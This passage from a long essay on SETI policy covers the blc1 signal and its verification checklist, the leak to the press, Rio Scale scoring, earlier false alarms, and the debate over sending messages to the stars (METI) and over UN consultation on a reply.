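The spacing of these lookalikes suggested intermodulation, in which two signals of frequencies f₁ and f₂ mix in imperfect electronics and produce extra signals at combinations such as mf₁ + nf₂ and mf₁ − nf₂, where m and n are whole numbers. If one of the original signals drifts, the extra signals drift too, and a minus sign before the drifting frequency reverses the direction, which accounts for the mirror images. The frequencies of blc1 and three lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 megahertz, differed by whole multiples of about two megahertz, a common frequency for the clocks that time digital circuits. At least two of these three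 lookalikes also appeared in four of the five earlier and later examples.

This explanation still requires blc1 to have faded, by coincidence, whenever the telescope pointed away from its target. But there may have been hundreds of these mixing products, each varying in its own way, and the software was designed to pick out any that faded at the right times. Smith and colleagues make the more general point that, since real alien transmitters are evidently rare, any signal that survives such a search is probably a freak case of human interference.

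Nobody has identified the device responsible. The team looked again with the same telescope on 19, 26 and 30 November 2020, and for twelve hours a day from 29 April to 3 May 2021, repeating the original schedule. They found nothing near the frequency. That alone would prove little, since an alien transmitter could also have stopped. The case for interference rests mainly on the lookalike signals. In Breakthrough Initiatives' *Breakthrough Listen Releases Analysis of Previously Detected Signal*, Andrew Siemion, the programme's leader, called an origin at Proxima Centauri "highly unlikely". Sheikh and colleagues go further and state that blc1 was not an extraterrestrial technosignature. The evidence that blc1 and the lookalikes share an origin seems good enough to support that stronger claim.

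### A checklist that needed no aliens

There had been plenty of discussion about what to do if a signal got this far, Sheikh writes, but the project had never had to put it into practice. Earlier searches had relied heavily on looking again. Her paper turned the team's experience into a list of ten checks:

1. Confirm that the instruments were working.
2. Look for fainter traces in the reference observations.
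3. Check for catalogued interference at the same frequency.
4. Compare the drift with that of human technology.
5. Compare it with the motions expected in the target system and the solar system.
6. Search the observatory's archive for other appearances.
7. Search other frequencies in the same observation.
8. Assess whether any similar signals have the same cause.
9. If they do, find out whether they are interference.
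10. Observe the target again, with the same instrument and with others.

This list is far more specific than the Declaration, which calls for independent observations and leaves the details to the discoverer. It also covers much less, since it suits a steady, narrowband radio signal found with a single dish. An astronomer who found an odd infrared source would need a different list.

Only the fifth check involves any guess about the senders, and Sheikh and colleagues warn that it can't rule a signal out, because aliens could put a transmitter anywhere or vary its frequency on purpose. The other nine concern telescopes, archives and human electronics. The team could write them because it had a real recording to work on, even though no alien had sent it. Astronomers can therefore develop detailed verification procedures without knowing of any aliens, and future false alarms will give them more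 chances to improve those procedures. The rules on replying were untested in 1989, and more false alarms won't test them, because a false alarm ends before anyone has to convene a consultation.

The verification was incomplete by the standard of its own tenth step. All the repeat observations in the paper used Parkes, with the same receiver and recording system, and one collaboration did the analysis. This mattered little only because the lookalikes had turned up. The paper recommends observing such targets from two sites at once, and notes that Parkes and the MeerKAT array in South Africa can observe Proxima Centauri simultaneously for about four and a half hours at a time.

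The eighteen-month delay between recording the signal and discovering it was a bigger handicap, because nobody could point a second telescope at the star while the signal was there. Sheikh and colleagues ask how searches that collect this much data could move towards analysing it in real time. They also warn against saving storage by keeping only small excerpts around interesting signals, because the evidence against blc1 was at frequencies hundreds of megahertz away.

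### The leak

When the Guardian published the story on 18 December 2020, the team had made three repeat observations and still had months of analysis ahead. The newspaper's source, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Looking for Aliens Investigate Radio Beam 'From Nearby Star'* (2020), was someone "in the astronomy community" who asked for anonymity because the work was unfinished. The source called blc1 the first serious candidate since the "Wow! signal", a strong burst that an American telescope picked up in 1977 and nobody has found again. In the SETI Institute's *Did Proxima Centauri Just Call to Say Hello?*, astronomer Franck Marchis said the leak came from a Breakthrough Listen scientist.

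The scientists involved then spoke to Scientific American, as Davis (2020) recounted four days after the leak. The Washington Post, Fox News, Forbes and Smithsonian Magazine had all covered the subject by the end of the month, according to a list of press coverage from the SETI Institute (2020).

The 2010 version of the Declaration, then in force, ruled out premature disclosures. Whoever spoke to The Guardian ignored that rule. Once the story was out, the rest of the team largely followed the Declaration by answering questions, describing the signal's odd features, and saying that it was almost certainly interference. Pete Worden, the executive director of the Breakthrough Initiatives, put the chance of a human cause at 99.9 per cent.

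The team could not give a final answer for another ten months. Scientific American had reported that a paper would appear in early 2021, but the two papers came out only in late October. Centauri Dreams' *BLC1 the Proxima signal and what we learned* (2021) covered them that month. The team published its data and software with the papers so that anyone could check the conclusion.

The leak seems to have done little harm. The researchers had to discuss unfinished work in public, but since none of them had claimed to have found aliens, they had nothing to retract. Marchis complained of too little disclosure, asking why the observers had not immediately alerted other astronomers who could try to confirm the signal. An early alert could have brought in other telescopes and made the check more independent. But by October 2020 the signal was already a year and a half old, so speed would have helped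 the team less than it would have with a live signal.

### Scoring blc1 on the Rio Scale

Astronomers already had a tool for telling the public how seriously to take such a story. Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented the Rio Scale in Rio de Janeiro in 2000, and the Academy's SETI committee adopted it, according to the *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018). It scores a claimed detection from 0 to 10. Forgan, Wright and colleagues revised the scale in *Rio 2.0* (2018) because it tended to rate signals more highly than experts did and researchers had largely stopped using it.

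The score is R = Q × δ. Q measures how much the discovery would matter if it were real, based on how near the source is, whether people could communicate with it, and whether the senders know about us. δ is the probability that the signal really is from aliens. Because this is usually tiny, the 2018 revision works it out on a logarithmic scale:

J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

A rates how real and repeatable the phenomenon is, B rates how sure experts are that the instrument did not produce it, and C rates how sure they are that it is neither natural nor human. Each goes up to 10. A J of 10 means certainty, and the probability falls by a factor of ten for every two points below that. Forgan and colleagues also use J to advise journalists. A J of 4 or less warrants no press interest, a 7 or 8 might merit an offbeat news item, and a 10 should be on every front page.

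Sheikh and colleagues scored blc1 in the paper that reported the finished analysis. The earlier score in the table is a reconstruction. Worden's 99.9 per cent leaves at most a 0.001 chance that the signal came from aliens, so J is at most 4. The questionnaire also gives 4 if someone answers it generously, as they might have in December 2020, by saying that the signal definitely occurred but only once, that experts doubt the instrument caused it, and that it matches no known natural or human source.

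| | December 2020 (reconstructed) | After the analysis (Sheikh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A, real and repeatable | 7 | 6 |
| B, not the instrument | 10 | 8 |
| C, not natural or human | 7 | 1 |
| J | 4 | 0 |
| δ, probability of aliens | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Q, consequences if real | 7 | 7 |
| R, the Rio score | 0.007 | 0 |

The formula gives a J of −5 for the later scores, but the paper reports 0, presumably because the online calculator does not go below 0. Q is high in both columns because Proxima Centauri is close enough for an exchange of messages within twenty years.

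Even on the generous reading, the story reported worldwide in December 2020 warranted no press interest. A published score might have helped reporters see that. Forgan and colleagues had urged teams to score a signal immediately, update the score as data arrived, and have outsiders score it too.

But R, the figure meant for the public, would have been nearly useless for following the investigation. The best signal in the programme's history scored 0.007 out of 10 before the analysis and almost zero afterwards. Sheikh and colleagues complained that the scale is not very informative about signals like blc1 and suggested a new one, perhaps logarithmic. J is already logarithmic, but it is an intermediate step in calculating R.

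Neither the 2026 Declaration nor the drafters' account of the revision explains why the Rio Scale was dropped. The most likely reason is that it was not being used. When the 2018 version appeared, the University of St Andrews' *How can you tell if that ET story is real?* announced that it had gone to the Academy's committee for ratification, but Forgan and colleagues had already recognized that people would not use the scale until it was calibrated, which required many people to use it. The variety of possible evidence may also have made a single scale less attractive. In 2025 other researchers proposed a separate "Loeb Scale" for interstellar objects that enter the solar system, and *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) called a special scale for them premature.

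Anyone may still publish a score even though the requirement was dropped, and the guidelines the Academy promised in its place are forthcoming. Garrett's October 2026 paper, *Beyond the Beacon*, mentions that researchers recently presented a draft on communicating science and risk.

### Green Bank in 1997 and a Russian signal in 2015

News of an unverified signal had also leaked before blc1. In June 1997 the SETI Institute's Project Phoenix picked up a narrowband signal while observing a star with the 140-foot telescope at Green Bank in West Virginia. The signal disappeared when the astronomers pointed the telescope away from the star and returned when they pointed it back. The second telescope they normally used to check signals, in Georgia, was out of service. It took them most of a day to trace the signal to SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres away.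 Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the institute, has often recalled that The New York Times called while they were still checking, and that nobody from the government did.

The 1989 rules worked fairly well. The team tested the signal before announcing anything and found the cause themselves. But the independent check failed because a telescope was broken, and the signal stayed confidential for less than a day. The team lost some sleep and a day of observing.

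Astronomers at the RATAN-600 radio telescope in southern Russia handled a possible signal differently. In May 2015 they recorded a brief burst from the direction of HD 164595, a Sun-like star about 95 light years away. They saw it once in 39 attempts, and their receiver covered too broad a band of frequencies to show whether the signal was narrow. For more than a year they did not ask the wider SETI community to look. The news came out in late August 2016 through a presentation circulating among researchers, and it spread around the world within days. The SETI Institute observed the star with its Allen Telescope Array and found nothing. The Russian observatory soon said that the burst was most probably terrestrial.

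Verification failed in this case. The discoverers made no premature claim, but they did not get the independent observations that the 2010 Declaration called for, and by the time other telescopes looked, it was too late to catch a repeat soon after the burst. Astronomers spent telescope time on a signal that a few early enquiries might have ruled out, and the public heard about it before anyone had properly checked it.

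Secrecy lasted hours at Green Bank, fifteen months in Russia and about eight weeks for blc1. It failed partly because verifying a signal spreads the news. Garrett points out in his October paper that other observatories can't check a source unless the discoverers tell them where and how to look. Each additional telescope makes the result more reliable but also brings in more people who might talk. The blc1 analysis had eighteen authors before any outside observatory had taken part.

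The 2026 text fits this experience better than the 2010 ban on premature disclosures did, because it also covers what a team should do after the news becomes public. The blc1 team had done most of this five years earlier, but correcting the record promptly was hard because the correction had to wait for the analysis.

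## Messages sent to the stars without consultation

People have sent messages to the stars without waiting to discover aliens. Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, counted 16 distinct messages to 26 targets, in addition to the plaques and records aboard the Pioneer and Voyager spacecraft. The Declaration excludes such messages (METI) in a footnote, so anyone with access to a suitable transmitter can decide alone to send one.

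### Who decided to transmit

On 16 November 1974, at a ceremony for its upgraded equipment, the Arecibo observatory used its new radar transmitter to send a 1,679-bit picture, composed by Drake with Sagan and others, towards the star cluster M13. According to EconoTimes' *Arecibo's 1974 Message Demonstrated Its Upgraded Radio Telescope*, Cornell University describes the event as symbolic rather than an attempt at contact. Only people connected with the observatory took part in the decision. Zaitsev recalls in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that after the message was sent, Martin Ryle, a British radio astronomer who won a Nobel Prize that year, publicly proposed a ban on any further attempts, but no ban followed.

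The next senders needed even less institutional backing. In August 1983 the astronomers Masaki Morimoto and Hisashi Hirabayashi used a dish at Stanford University to send thirteen drawings to the star Altair, for the fifteenth anniversary of the Japanese comics magazine Weekly Shonen Jump. *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (Williams, 2026) reports that the last page has the word "toast" in Japanese and English and the chemical formula for alcohol. Altair is 16.7 light years away, so an immediate reply would have arrived in about 2017.

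Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio astronomer, became the most persistent sender. He helped transmit Cosmic Call 1 in 1999, the Teen Age Message in 2001 and Cosmic Call 2 in 2003, all from a 70-metre radar dish near Evpatoria in Crimea. Cosmic Call 1 lasted sixteen hours in total, compared with three minutes for the Arecibo message, and used about a hundred times as much energy. A Texas start-up sponsored the two Cosmic Calls, and a group of Russian teenagers contributed to the Teen Age Message, which included theremin music. The first message should reach its target star in 2036.

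In October 2008 the same dish sent A Message From Earth towards Gliese 581, a star about 20 light years away. The social network Bebo had picked the 501 messages in the transmission through a competition among its users. The users had a say in the content, but nobody asked them, or anyone else who would share the consequences, whether to transmit it.

In 2017, the organisers of Sónar, a music festival in Barcelona, sent a message to GJ 273b, a planet orbiting a red dwarf 12.4 light years away, to celebrate the festival's 25th anniversary. According to Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos II*, they sought help from a Catalan space institute and METI International. The festival therefore had expert advice, but one of its two advisers, METI International, exists to promote sending messages to nearby stars. The team transmitted a scientific and mathematical tutorial and 33 short pieces of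 music over three days in October, using a 32-metre antenna at Tromsø in Norway. Scientific American reported that they chose the star mainly because it was close enough for a fairly quick answer. Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley, compared the project to shouting in a forest before knowing whether it contains tigers. Digital Trends also quoted the project's defence, which was that the message did not increase the risk of alerting anyone to our existence.

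On 31 May 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental body, and the Vienna Tourist Board transmitted *The Blue Danube* from a 35-metre antenna at Cebreros in Spain to mark Johann Strauss II's 200th birthday and ESA's 50th anniversary. They aimed at the Voyager 1 spacecraft rather than a star, and the signal passed it after about 23 hours. ESA (2025) describes a live performance, but *Strauss’ ‘Blue Danube’ is beamed into space as Vienna celebrates*, published by infonews.ca, reports that the version sent came from a rehearsal. ESA's account lists the guests, including the Austrian ambassador to Spain, but mentions no consultation about whether to transmit. Few people would have expected any, because the antenna routinely sends commands to distant spacecraft.

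In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, Jacob Haqq-Misra and three colleagues concluded that earlier messages had been sent without significant international consultation. In practice, the senders needed permission only from the people who ran the transmitters. That permission can be hard to get. Cortellesi, who favours transmitting, complains that opponents have repeatedly kept supporters from getting time on large radio telescopes. It was not an obstacle at Arecibo in 1974 or Cebreros in 2025, where the transmissions were part of the operators' own celebrations.

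### The split among SETI researchers

In the mid-2000s, the Academy's SETI committee tried to agree on rules for transmissions. Michaud and Billingham, who had shaped the 1989 Declaration, wanted a second protocol calling for international consultation before any deliberate transmission, whether or not anyone had detected a signal. Other members thought this went beyond the committee's business. The group dropped the wording, and both men resigned. Garrett presumably had this quarrel in mind when he kept METI out of the 2026 revision.

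In an October 2006 editorial, published after a meeting of the committee, *Nature* warned that even contact with a benign civilisation could have serious repercussions. In 2007 the committee adopted the San Marino Scale, which Iván Almár and Paul Shuch had devised to rate a transmission by its strength and information content. The members thus agreed on how to measure a transmission, though not on whether anyone should need permission to send one.

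Zaitsev, who supported transmitting, rejected the committee's authority. He argued that SETI researchers were competent to judge only whether transmitting would help their own search. He saw METI's larger purpose as telling other civilisations that they are not alone, and he proposed a separate institute and a separate Academy study group to consider it. James Benford, a microwave physicist, later debated him in public. Benford recalls in Centauri Dreams arguing for public discussion of the question "Who speaks for Earth?"

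The dispute peaked in February 2015, when supporters and opponents debated at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. That week a group that included Andrew Siemion of Berkeley, Werthimer and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed a statement that a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must occur before any message is sent". Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute replied in an essay the next month that it was better to risk contact than to fear the stars for ever.

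The statement had some effect on people who were already sympathetic. In July 2015 the Breakthrough Initiatives announced a competition to write a message, with a million dollars in prizes, and promised not to transmit anything until after a wide debate. The worldwide discussion never took place, and Sónar and METI International sent their message two years later.

### The case for a moratorium and the replies to it

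Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, give the fullest argument for stopping transmissions. They want a moratorium until international meetings of experts and non-experts reach a consensus. Their argument, like those of most other critics, depends on four premises.

**Contact could be catastrophic.** Humans acquired radio only recently, so any civilisation that receives a message is probably much older than ours and may have powers we cannot anticipate. Hawking pointed to what happened to the peoples of the Caribbean after Columbus arrived. Billingham and Benford add that NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 crew because nobody could rule out a biological hazard from the Moon, and they think the same caution should apply to sending messages.

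Cortellesi answers that human history is a sample of one and therefore weak evidence about other species. A civilisation that could cross interstellar space to destroy us could presumably solve its problems nearer home with less effort. It would also be acting on very old information, because a society a thousand light years away could not know whether the senders had since died out or become dangerous. Other defenders hope for large benefits, such as scientific knowledge or advice on surviving our own technology. These replies make an attack seem less likely, but the premise is only that one is possible, and there is no better evidence that aliens would be generous than that they would be hostile.

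**A powerful beam makes Earth easier to detect.** Defenders respond that we gave ourselves away long ago. How far this is true depends on the type of signal. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues estimate that the greatest distance at which a receiver can detect a transmission grows as

r ∝ √(PG / Bν)

where P is the transmitter's power, G measures how tightly the antenna focuses it, B is the bandwidth and ν is the frequency. Spreading the same power over a hundred times the bandwidth cuts the range by a factor of ten. The table gives their estimates for aliens with a receiving array of one square kilometre.

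| Transmission | Bandwidth (hertz) | Range (light years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and television, broadband | about 1,000,000,000 | 0.03 |
| Messages from the Lone Signal project | 60,000 | 1.5 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 1 | 50 |
| Evpatoria radar, steady tone | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| US missile-warning radar | 0.1 | 60,000 |
| Arecibo radar, steady tone | 0.1 | 200,000 |

The company behind Lone Signal, which sent messages from the public in 2013, paid for this research and asked for its transmitter to be included. The transmitter's range turned out to be 1.5 light years. No star other than the Sun is that close, so the messages were unlikely to put anyone in danger but also unlikely to reach another civilization.

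Billingham and Benford similarly find that neither a telescope like the one that sent Cosmic Call 1 nor an array the size of the planned Square Kilometre Array could read the message at its nearest target, about 52 light years away. Even at the slower of the message's two data rates, the telescope could read it from only 3 light years and the array from 19. By adding up the signal's energy over four hours, they could detect it from 108 and 648 light years respectively, but would lose the content. Billingham and Benford judge the messages sent so far very unlikely to be detected, so their case for a moratorium has to rest mainly on stronger transmissions in future.

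Earth's accidental signals are also less revealing than defenders of deliberate messages suggest. Early broadcasts have travelled more than 100 light years, but Bentley (2026), in *We may have accidentally sent the strangest messages to 29 alien worlds*, thinks they would be too weak to decipher. Radar beams reach much further, but each covers a tiny part of the sky, often briefly. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports a Penn State analysis of twenty years of NASA's communications with its spacecraft. A distant observer in line with Earth and Mars would have been inside one of the beams sent towards Mars 77 per cent of the time. Observers in most other directions would have been far less likely to be in a beam. Earth is therefore detectable from some places, but a strong message aimed for years at a star that the radars have missed would make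 Earth significantly easier to detect from there. Cortellesi points out that city lights and industrial gases in the atmosphere might also reveal us to anyone with a good enough telescope.

Haqq-Misra and his colleagues sensibly set their threshold at Earth's ordinary radio leakage. They see no added danger in messages harder to detect than that and would let them continue, but they reach no verdict on stronger ones. John Gertz, a prominent critic of METI, has proposed a similar threshold, with a ban on deliberate signals to other stars that are more powerful than a television broadcast. The two sides disagree less about the transmissions already sent than their language suggests.

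Nobody can take back a radio message, because it travels at the speed of light, whereas people who wait can still transmit later. This seems a good reason to wait. But Haqq-Misra (2018) argues in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* that waiting helps only if we expect to learn something, and that we can't learn whether contact with aliens would be good or bad without finding them. If so, a moratorium until we know more would amount to a ban until SETI succeeds.

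He tries to prove this with a result from computer science. He imagines a program that could take any body of evidence and work out whether contact would be beneficial, and a second program that monitors the first and stops only if the first reaches an answer. He argues that asking whether the second program will stop is an instance of the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can solve that problem for every program. The proof doesn't work. To show that a question is undecidable, one must show that a method for answering it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows only the reverse, that a solution to the halting problem would help to answer his question, which is also true of many easy questions.

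The informal version of the argument is better, though still too strong. Finding traces of many extinct civilisations, or finding none on thousands of well-studied planets, would not settle the matter but could reasonably change people's estimates. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues had suggested earlier that observing distant planets might help. The objection also doesn't address Billingham and Benford's proposal, which would end the moratorium when there is a consensus. People can reach a consensus without learning anything new about aliens, just as they agree on other risks they can't measure.

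The SETI paradox is an argument against waiting. If every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. Zaitsev thought this was reason enough to transmit. It is a reason for some civilisation in the galaxy to transmit, but it does not show that ours should, or that a delay of a few decades would matter.

If a message brought disaster, it would harm billions of people who had no part in sending it. Critics therefore compare METI to an experiment on human subjects without their consent. Billingham and Benford ask whether such decisions should be left to individuals or small groups. They argue that if consultation is right before answering a known signal, it is even more important before transmitting when no signal has been received. This last claim is doubtful, because an answer would go to someone known to have existed when the signal left, while a message sent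 blindly will probably reach nobody.

Defenders of these messages can reply that governments never asked the world's permission for military radars, which are easier to detect than any message so far. Zaitsev called it a double standard to object to the messages but not the radars. It is one, although the radars protect people from missiles and a message to the stars has no comparable use. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues also think that a ban on all transmissions could not be enforced. A ban on strong ones would be easier to enforce, since Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would cost between $1.2 billion and $6.8 billion, and few people could build one unnoticed.

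This premise is the strongest of the four. Even someone who thinks the danger is tiny can agree that a music festival is an odd body to judge that danger for everyone else.

### An expected value with an unknown sign

Haqq-Misra puts the disagreement into a short formula:

U = p⟨M⟩ − C

U is the value of sending a message, p is the probability that aliens detect it, and C is the cost. ⟨M⟩ is the average value to humanity, positive or negative, of the aliens' possible responses, weighted by how likely each one is.

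Suppose, using invented numbers, that a message costs $10 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of being detected. A good response would be worth $1,000 trillion to humanity, and any remaining probability goes to responses that make no difference.

| Chance of a good response | Chance of a harmful response | Size of the harm | ⟨M⟩ | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | $1,000 trillion | +$100 trillion | +$90 million |
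| 20% | 30% | $1,000 trillion | −$100 trillion | −$110 million |
| 25% | 25% | $1,000 trillion | 0 | −$10 million |
| 30% | 4% | $10,000 trillion | −$100 trillion | −$110 million |

Moving ten percentage points from good to harmful outcomes turns a large net gain into a large net loss, and nobody has evidence that could justify either figure. Better knowledge of p would not help much. If detection were ten times as likely, the first row would rise to +$990 million and the second would fall to −$1,010 million, so the two sides would still disagree, with more at stake. The last row gives critics their strongest argument. They need not think that aliens are probably hostile, because even a small chance of a harm as great as extinction can outweigh a large chance of benefit.

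The formula also shows a weakness in the argument that a message adds no risk because Earth is already detectable. For a decision about one more message, p should be the *extra* chance of detection that the message brings. If aliens will notice us anyway, p is close to zero, which removes both the danger and the hoped-for benefits and leaves only the cost. Vakoch suggests that a message could still matter because aliens may have noticed us and be waiting for a deliberate greeting. But if a greeting can change what they do, it might change it for the worse, so the sender can no longer say that the message adds no risk.

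An earlier, fuller version of the model, by Haqq-Misra and his colleagues, allows for civilisations being too short-lived to converse. On the estimates that Drake and others made in 1961, the galaxy would have ten detectable civilisations, each lasting 10,000 years, and the nearest would be about 15,000 light years away. We would probably be extinct before our message arrived. The hopes and fears about contact would then no longer matter, leaving only the cost, the educational value of writing a message, and any value in leaving a record of ourselves.

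Since the sign of ⟨M⟩ is unknown, Haqq-Misra thinks that any policy has to assume one, and he describes three:

- *Precautionary malevolence* assumes that ⟨M⟩ is negative, as in the second row of the table. Nobody should transmit until SETI finds something.
- *Assumed benevolence* takes it to be positive, as in the first row. People should transmit whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, which may mean waiting for better lists of promising planets.
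- *Preliminary neutrality* sets it at zero, as in the third row. There is no strong reason to spend public money on METI, but private sponsors may do so at their own expense. If either listening or transmitting ever succeeds, all transmitting should stop while the world discusses it.

Haqq-Misra proposes the neutral policy and cites as evidence the lack of any reply to the few messages that could have had one by now. This is very weak evidence, because those messages were so faint. Treating the value of sending messages as zero is also not neutral in practice. Not knowing whether the value is positive or negative is different from knowing that it is zero, and someone who fears a small chance of extinction has no reason to accept zero as a compromise. The policy would let anyone who believes in the benefits go ahead, so the people most optimistic about aliens would decide whether to send messages.

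### Why the most optimistic group decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several groups can take an action that affects them all. Even if every group means well, some will overestimate the benefits, and only one of those groups needs to act. The action therefore happens more often than it should.

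Suppose that sending a powerful message would in fact be a mistake. Each group with a transmitter studies the question honestly, but has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it should send. (This p has nothing to do with the one in Haqq-Misra's formula.) The chance that a given group holds back is 1 − p. If n groups decide independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one transmits is

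1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, a single group will wrongly transmit one time in twenty. The chance that at least one group transmits rises to 40 per cent with ten groups and 92 per cent with fifty, even though each group is no more likely to err. If the ten groups transmitted only after a majority vote, at least six would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

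Real groups are not independent, because they read the same papers and argue at the same conferences. This makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. Still, the history of METI looks much like the model. Many of the people best placed to transmit signed the 2015 statement or promised to wait, but this did not stop those who disagreed with them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity". A group that is more eager to act than the others should take this as a sign that it may have misjudged, and consult or defer to them before acting. Under this principle, Zaitsev would have had to treat the opposition of experienced colleagues, which he called a phobia, as evidence that he might be wrong. Another remedy is to limit the number of groups able to transmit. The high price of a strong beacon already limits it somewhat, as do telescope operators who refuse requests.

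Releasing an AI model is like sending a message to the stars when any of several developers could release one, everyone would bear the harm, and nobody could recall the model once people had downloaded copies. Unlike the senders of messages, developers can test a model first and can withdraw it if they run it only on their own computers. They also stand to make money from it, which gives even a developer who sees the danger a reason to release it.

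Consultation can also lead to the opposite error, blocking a message that should be sent. Suppose a message is a good idea and any of a hundred states can veto it. If each state has a 5 per cent chance of objecting by mistake, the chance that at least one blocks the message is over 99 per cent. A majority vote would avoid both errors far more often than either letting anyone transmit or giving every state a veto. Billingham and Benford ask for a consensus, and the 2015 signatories asked for a discussion, but neither proposal specifies how many objections should stop a transmission.

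## United Nations consultation on a reply

In 1995, a group of SETI researchers led by Michaud wrote a Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence to propose who should approve a message. The 1989 Declaration had left that procedure to a separate agreement. The draft covered replies as well as messages sent before any detection.

The International Academy of Astronautics addressed nine principles to states, under which consultations would take place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) and other governmental and non-governmental organisations. Any interested state could take part and qualified groups could contribute, with the aim of producing recommendations "reflecting a consensus". The UN General Assembly "should consider making the decision" on whether to send a message and what to put in it. The message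 would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see the text before transmission. Because an exchange could last for many years, states should also consider a permanent institution to conduct it. No state should transmit until consultations had taken place, or cooperate with anyone who tried to transmit outside these rules.

This comes closer to a working procedure than anything in the Declaration. It names a forum for the talks and gives the decision to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. But it doesn't specify the majority required. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the members voting and others by a simple majority, so states would first have to agree on whether this question was important. COPUOS works by consensus, which revives the problem of mistaken vetoes, since any of its sixty-three members at the time could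 have blocked a recommendation. The Assembly could still act on recommendations from other bodies, though the draft does not explain what happens if they conflict.

The only sanction is refusal to cooperate. This might work against private senders, who usually need someone else's transmitter, but it would not stop a government that has its own.

### How the draft reached COPUOS

The International Academy of Astronautics could not put the draft on the committee's agenda, because only member governments can do that. Its position paper, *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, proposed that governments start with a non-binding declaration, as they had done before the Outer Space Treaty, and leave any formal agreement for later. The paper also predicted that UN bodies would probably give SETI little attention before a confirmed detection.

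In September 1996 the Academy sent the paper to all sixty-three member states and asked each foreign minister to consider introducing the draft. A year later some governments had expressed interest, but none had agreed to introduce it. "Apparently, each interested government would prefer that another government go first," Michaud reported.

The Academy then lowered its aims. Ernst Fasan, an Austrian space lawyer who chaired the subcommittee on communication, described the change in a 2000 report to the Academy's SETI Committee. The committee had wanted official recognition for both the 1989 Declaration and the 1995 draft. After consulting two people who knew COPUOS well, the Academy asked only for a brief mention in COPUOS's annual report and a copy of the position paper on file at the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs.

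Jill Tarter presented the paper in Vienna on 8 June 2000, and the committee agreed to both requests. According to paragraph 16 of the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2000), the Office should keep a copy "on file for review". In paragraph 157, an unnamed delegation said that the process for communicating with a newly discovered civilisation deserved serious consideration in future work, "while not necessarily requiring immediate action". The committee's legal subcommittee had no item on the subject on its draft agenda for 2001. "Thus, thanks to the excellent Presentation by J. Tarter, we succeeded!" Fasan wrote. The Academy had received what it asked for in June, but the result fell short of the 1996 aim because no government had taken up the draft.

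The lack of any known aliens is an obvious explanation, and the delegation's remark about immediate action supports it. But the same report shows that proposals on subjects that certainly existed could fail in COPUOS too. Some delegations wanted the legal subcommittee to review the law on space debris, which was already orbiting the Earth and on which a technical report had just been completed, but others called this premature. Argentina's proposal to discuss commercial space activities failed, as did a proposal by six states, including Russia and China, to discuss whether to write a comprehensive space convention. The subcommittee had been unable to agree on any new item for 2001, and the full committee added just one, on a draft convention about property interests in equipment.

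Space law is no easier to make today. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, finds broad agreement on removing debris and preventing satellite collisions, but "no viable pathway" for turning even widely accepted norms into binding law.

### Earlier discussions and the "alien ambassador"

COPUOS discussed the subject long before 2000, at its 1977 session. The chairman asked whether the committee could go on ignoring the possibility of contact, and Indonesia's representative proposed that its scientific subcommittee take up the search. The UN secretariat then prepared a background paper, *Messages to Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1977). It ends with questions, including whether a body such as the UN should sponsor future messages and whether somebody should keep a register of them, since a reply might take a very long time.

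By then the UN had already sent a message, although nobody had settled who could authorise one. In June 1977 fourteen members of the committee recorded greetings at an informal meeting. The two Voyager spacecraft carried these into space that August and September, along with a greeting from the Secretary-General, who spoke "on behalf of the people of our planet".

In 1977 and 1978, the General Assembly considered a related subject, research into unidentified flying objects, but not replies to extraterrestrials. Grenada wanted a UN agency or department to coordinate the research. According to Global Issues' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024), its draft resolutions never came to a vote. Instead, the Assembly adopted a decision each year. The 1978 decision, listed in the official record as decision 33/426 of 18 December (United Nations, 1978), invited "interested Member States" to coordinate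 research into extraterrestrial life at national level and to inform the Secretary-General of the results. It created no agency and did not oblige any state to act.

In September 2010 British newspapers reported that the UN was about to appoint Mazlan Othman, a Malaysian astrophysicist who ran its Office for Outer Space Affairs, as ambassador to aliens. Othman, whom Fasan had consulted ten years earlier, denied the story, and the UN had no such post. She had suggested in a talk that the UN was a suitable place to coordinate a response to a signal, which is roughly what the Academy had been proposing since 1995.

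### Gertz's case for regulation

John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, thinks voluntary rules are not enough. *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (Gertz 2016) argues that the matter is urgent because Breakthrough Listen had made a detection much more likely, China had opened the FAST telescope without committing to the Declaration, and a new organisation, METI International, intended to transmit. The paper adds that an alien probe might already be in the solar system, waiting for signs of technology.

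Gertz's main proposal is a standing committee of scientists, policymakers and other experts that would report to the UN Security Council. It would manage the checks on a detection, regulate powerful radar transmissions, and advise on whether and how to reply. Gertz does not explicitly say who would make the final decision, but presumably it would be the Security Council, since he wants its express approval for messages sent before a detection. He would establish the committee by amending the Outer Space Treaty.

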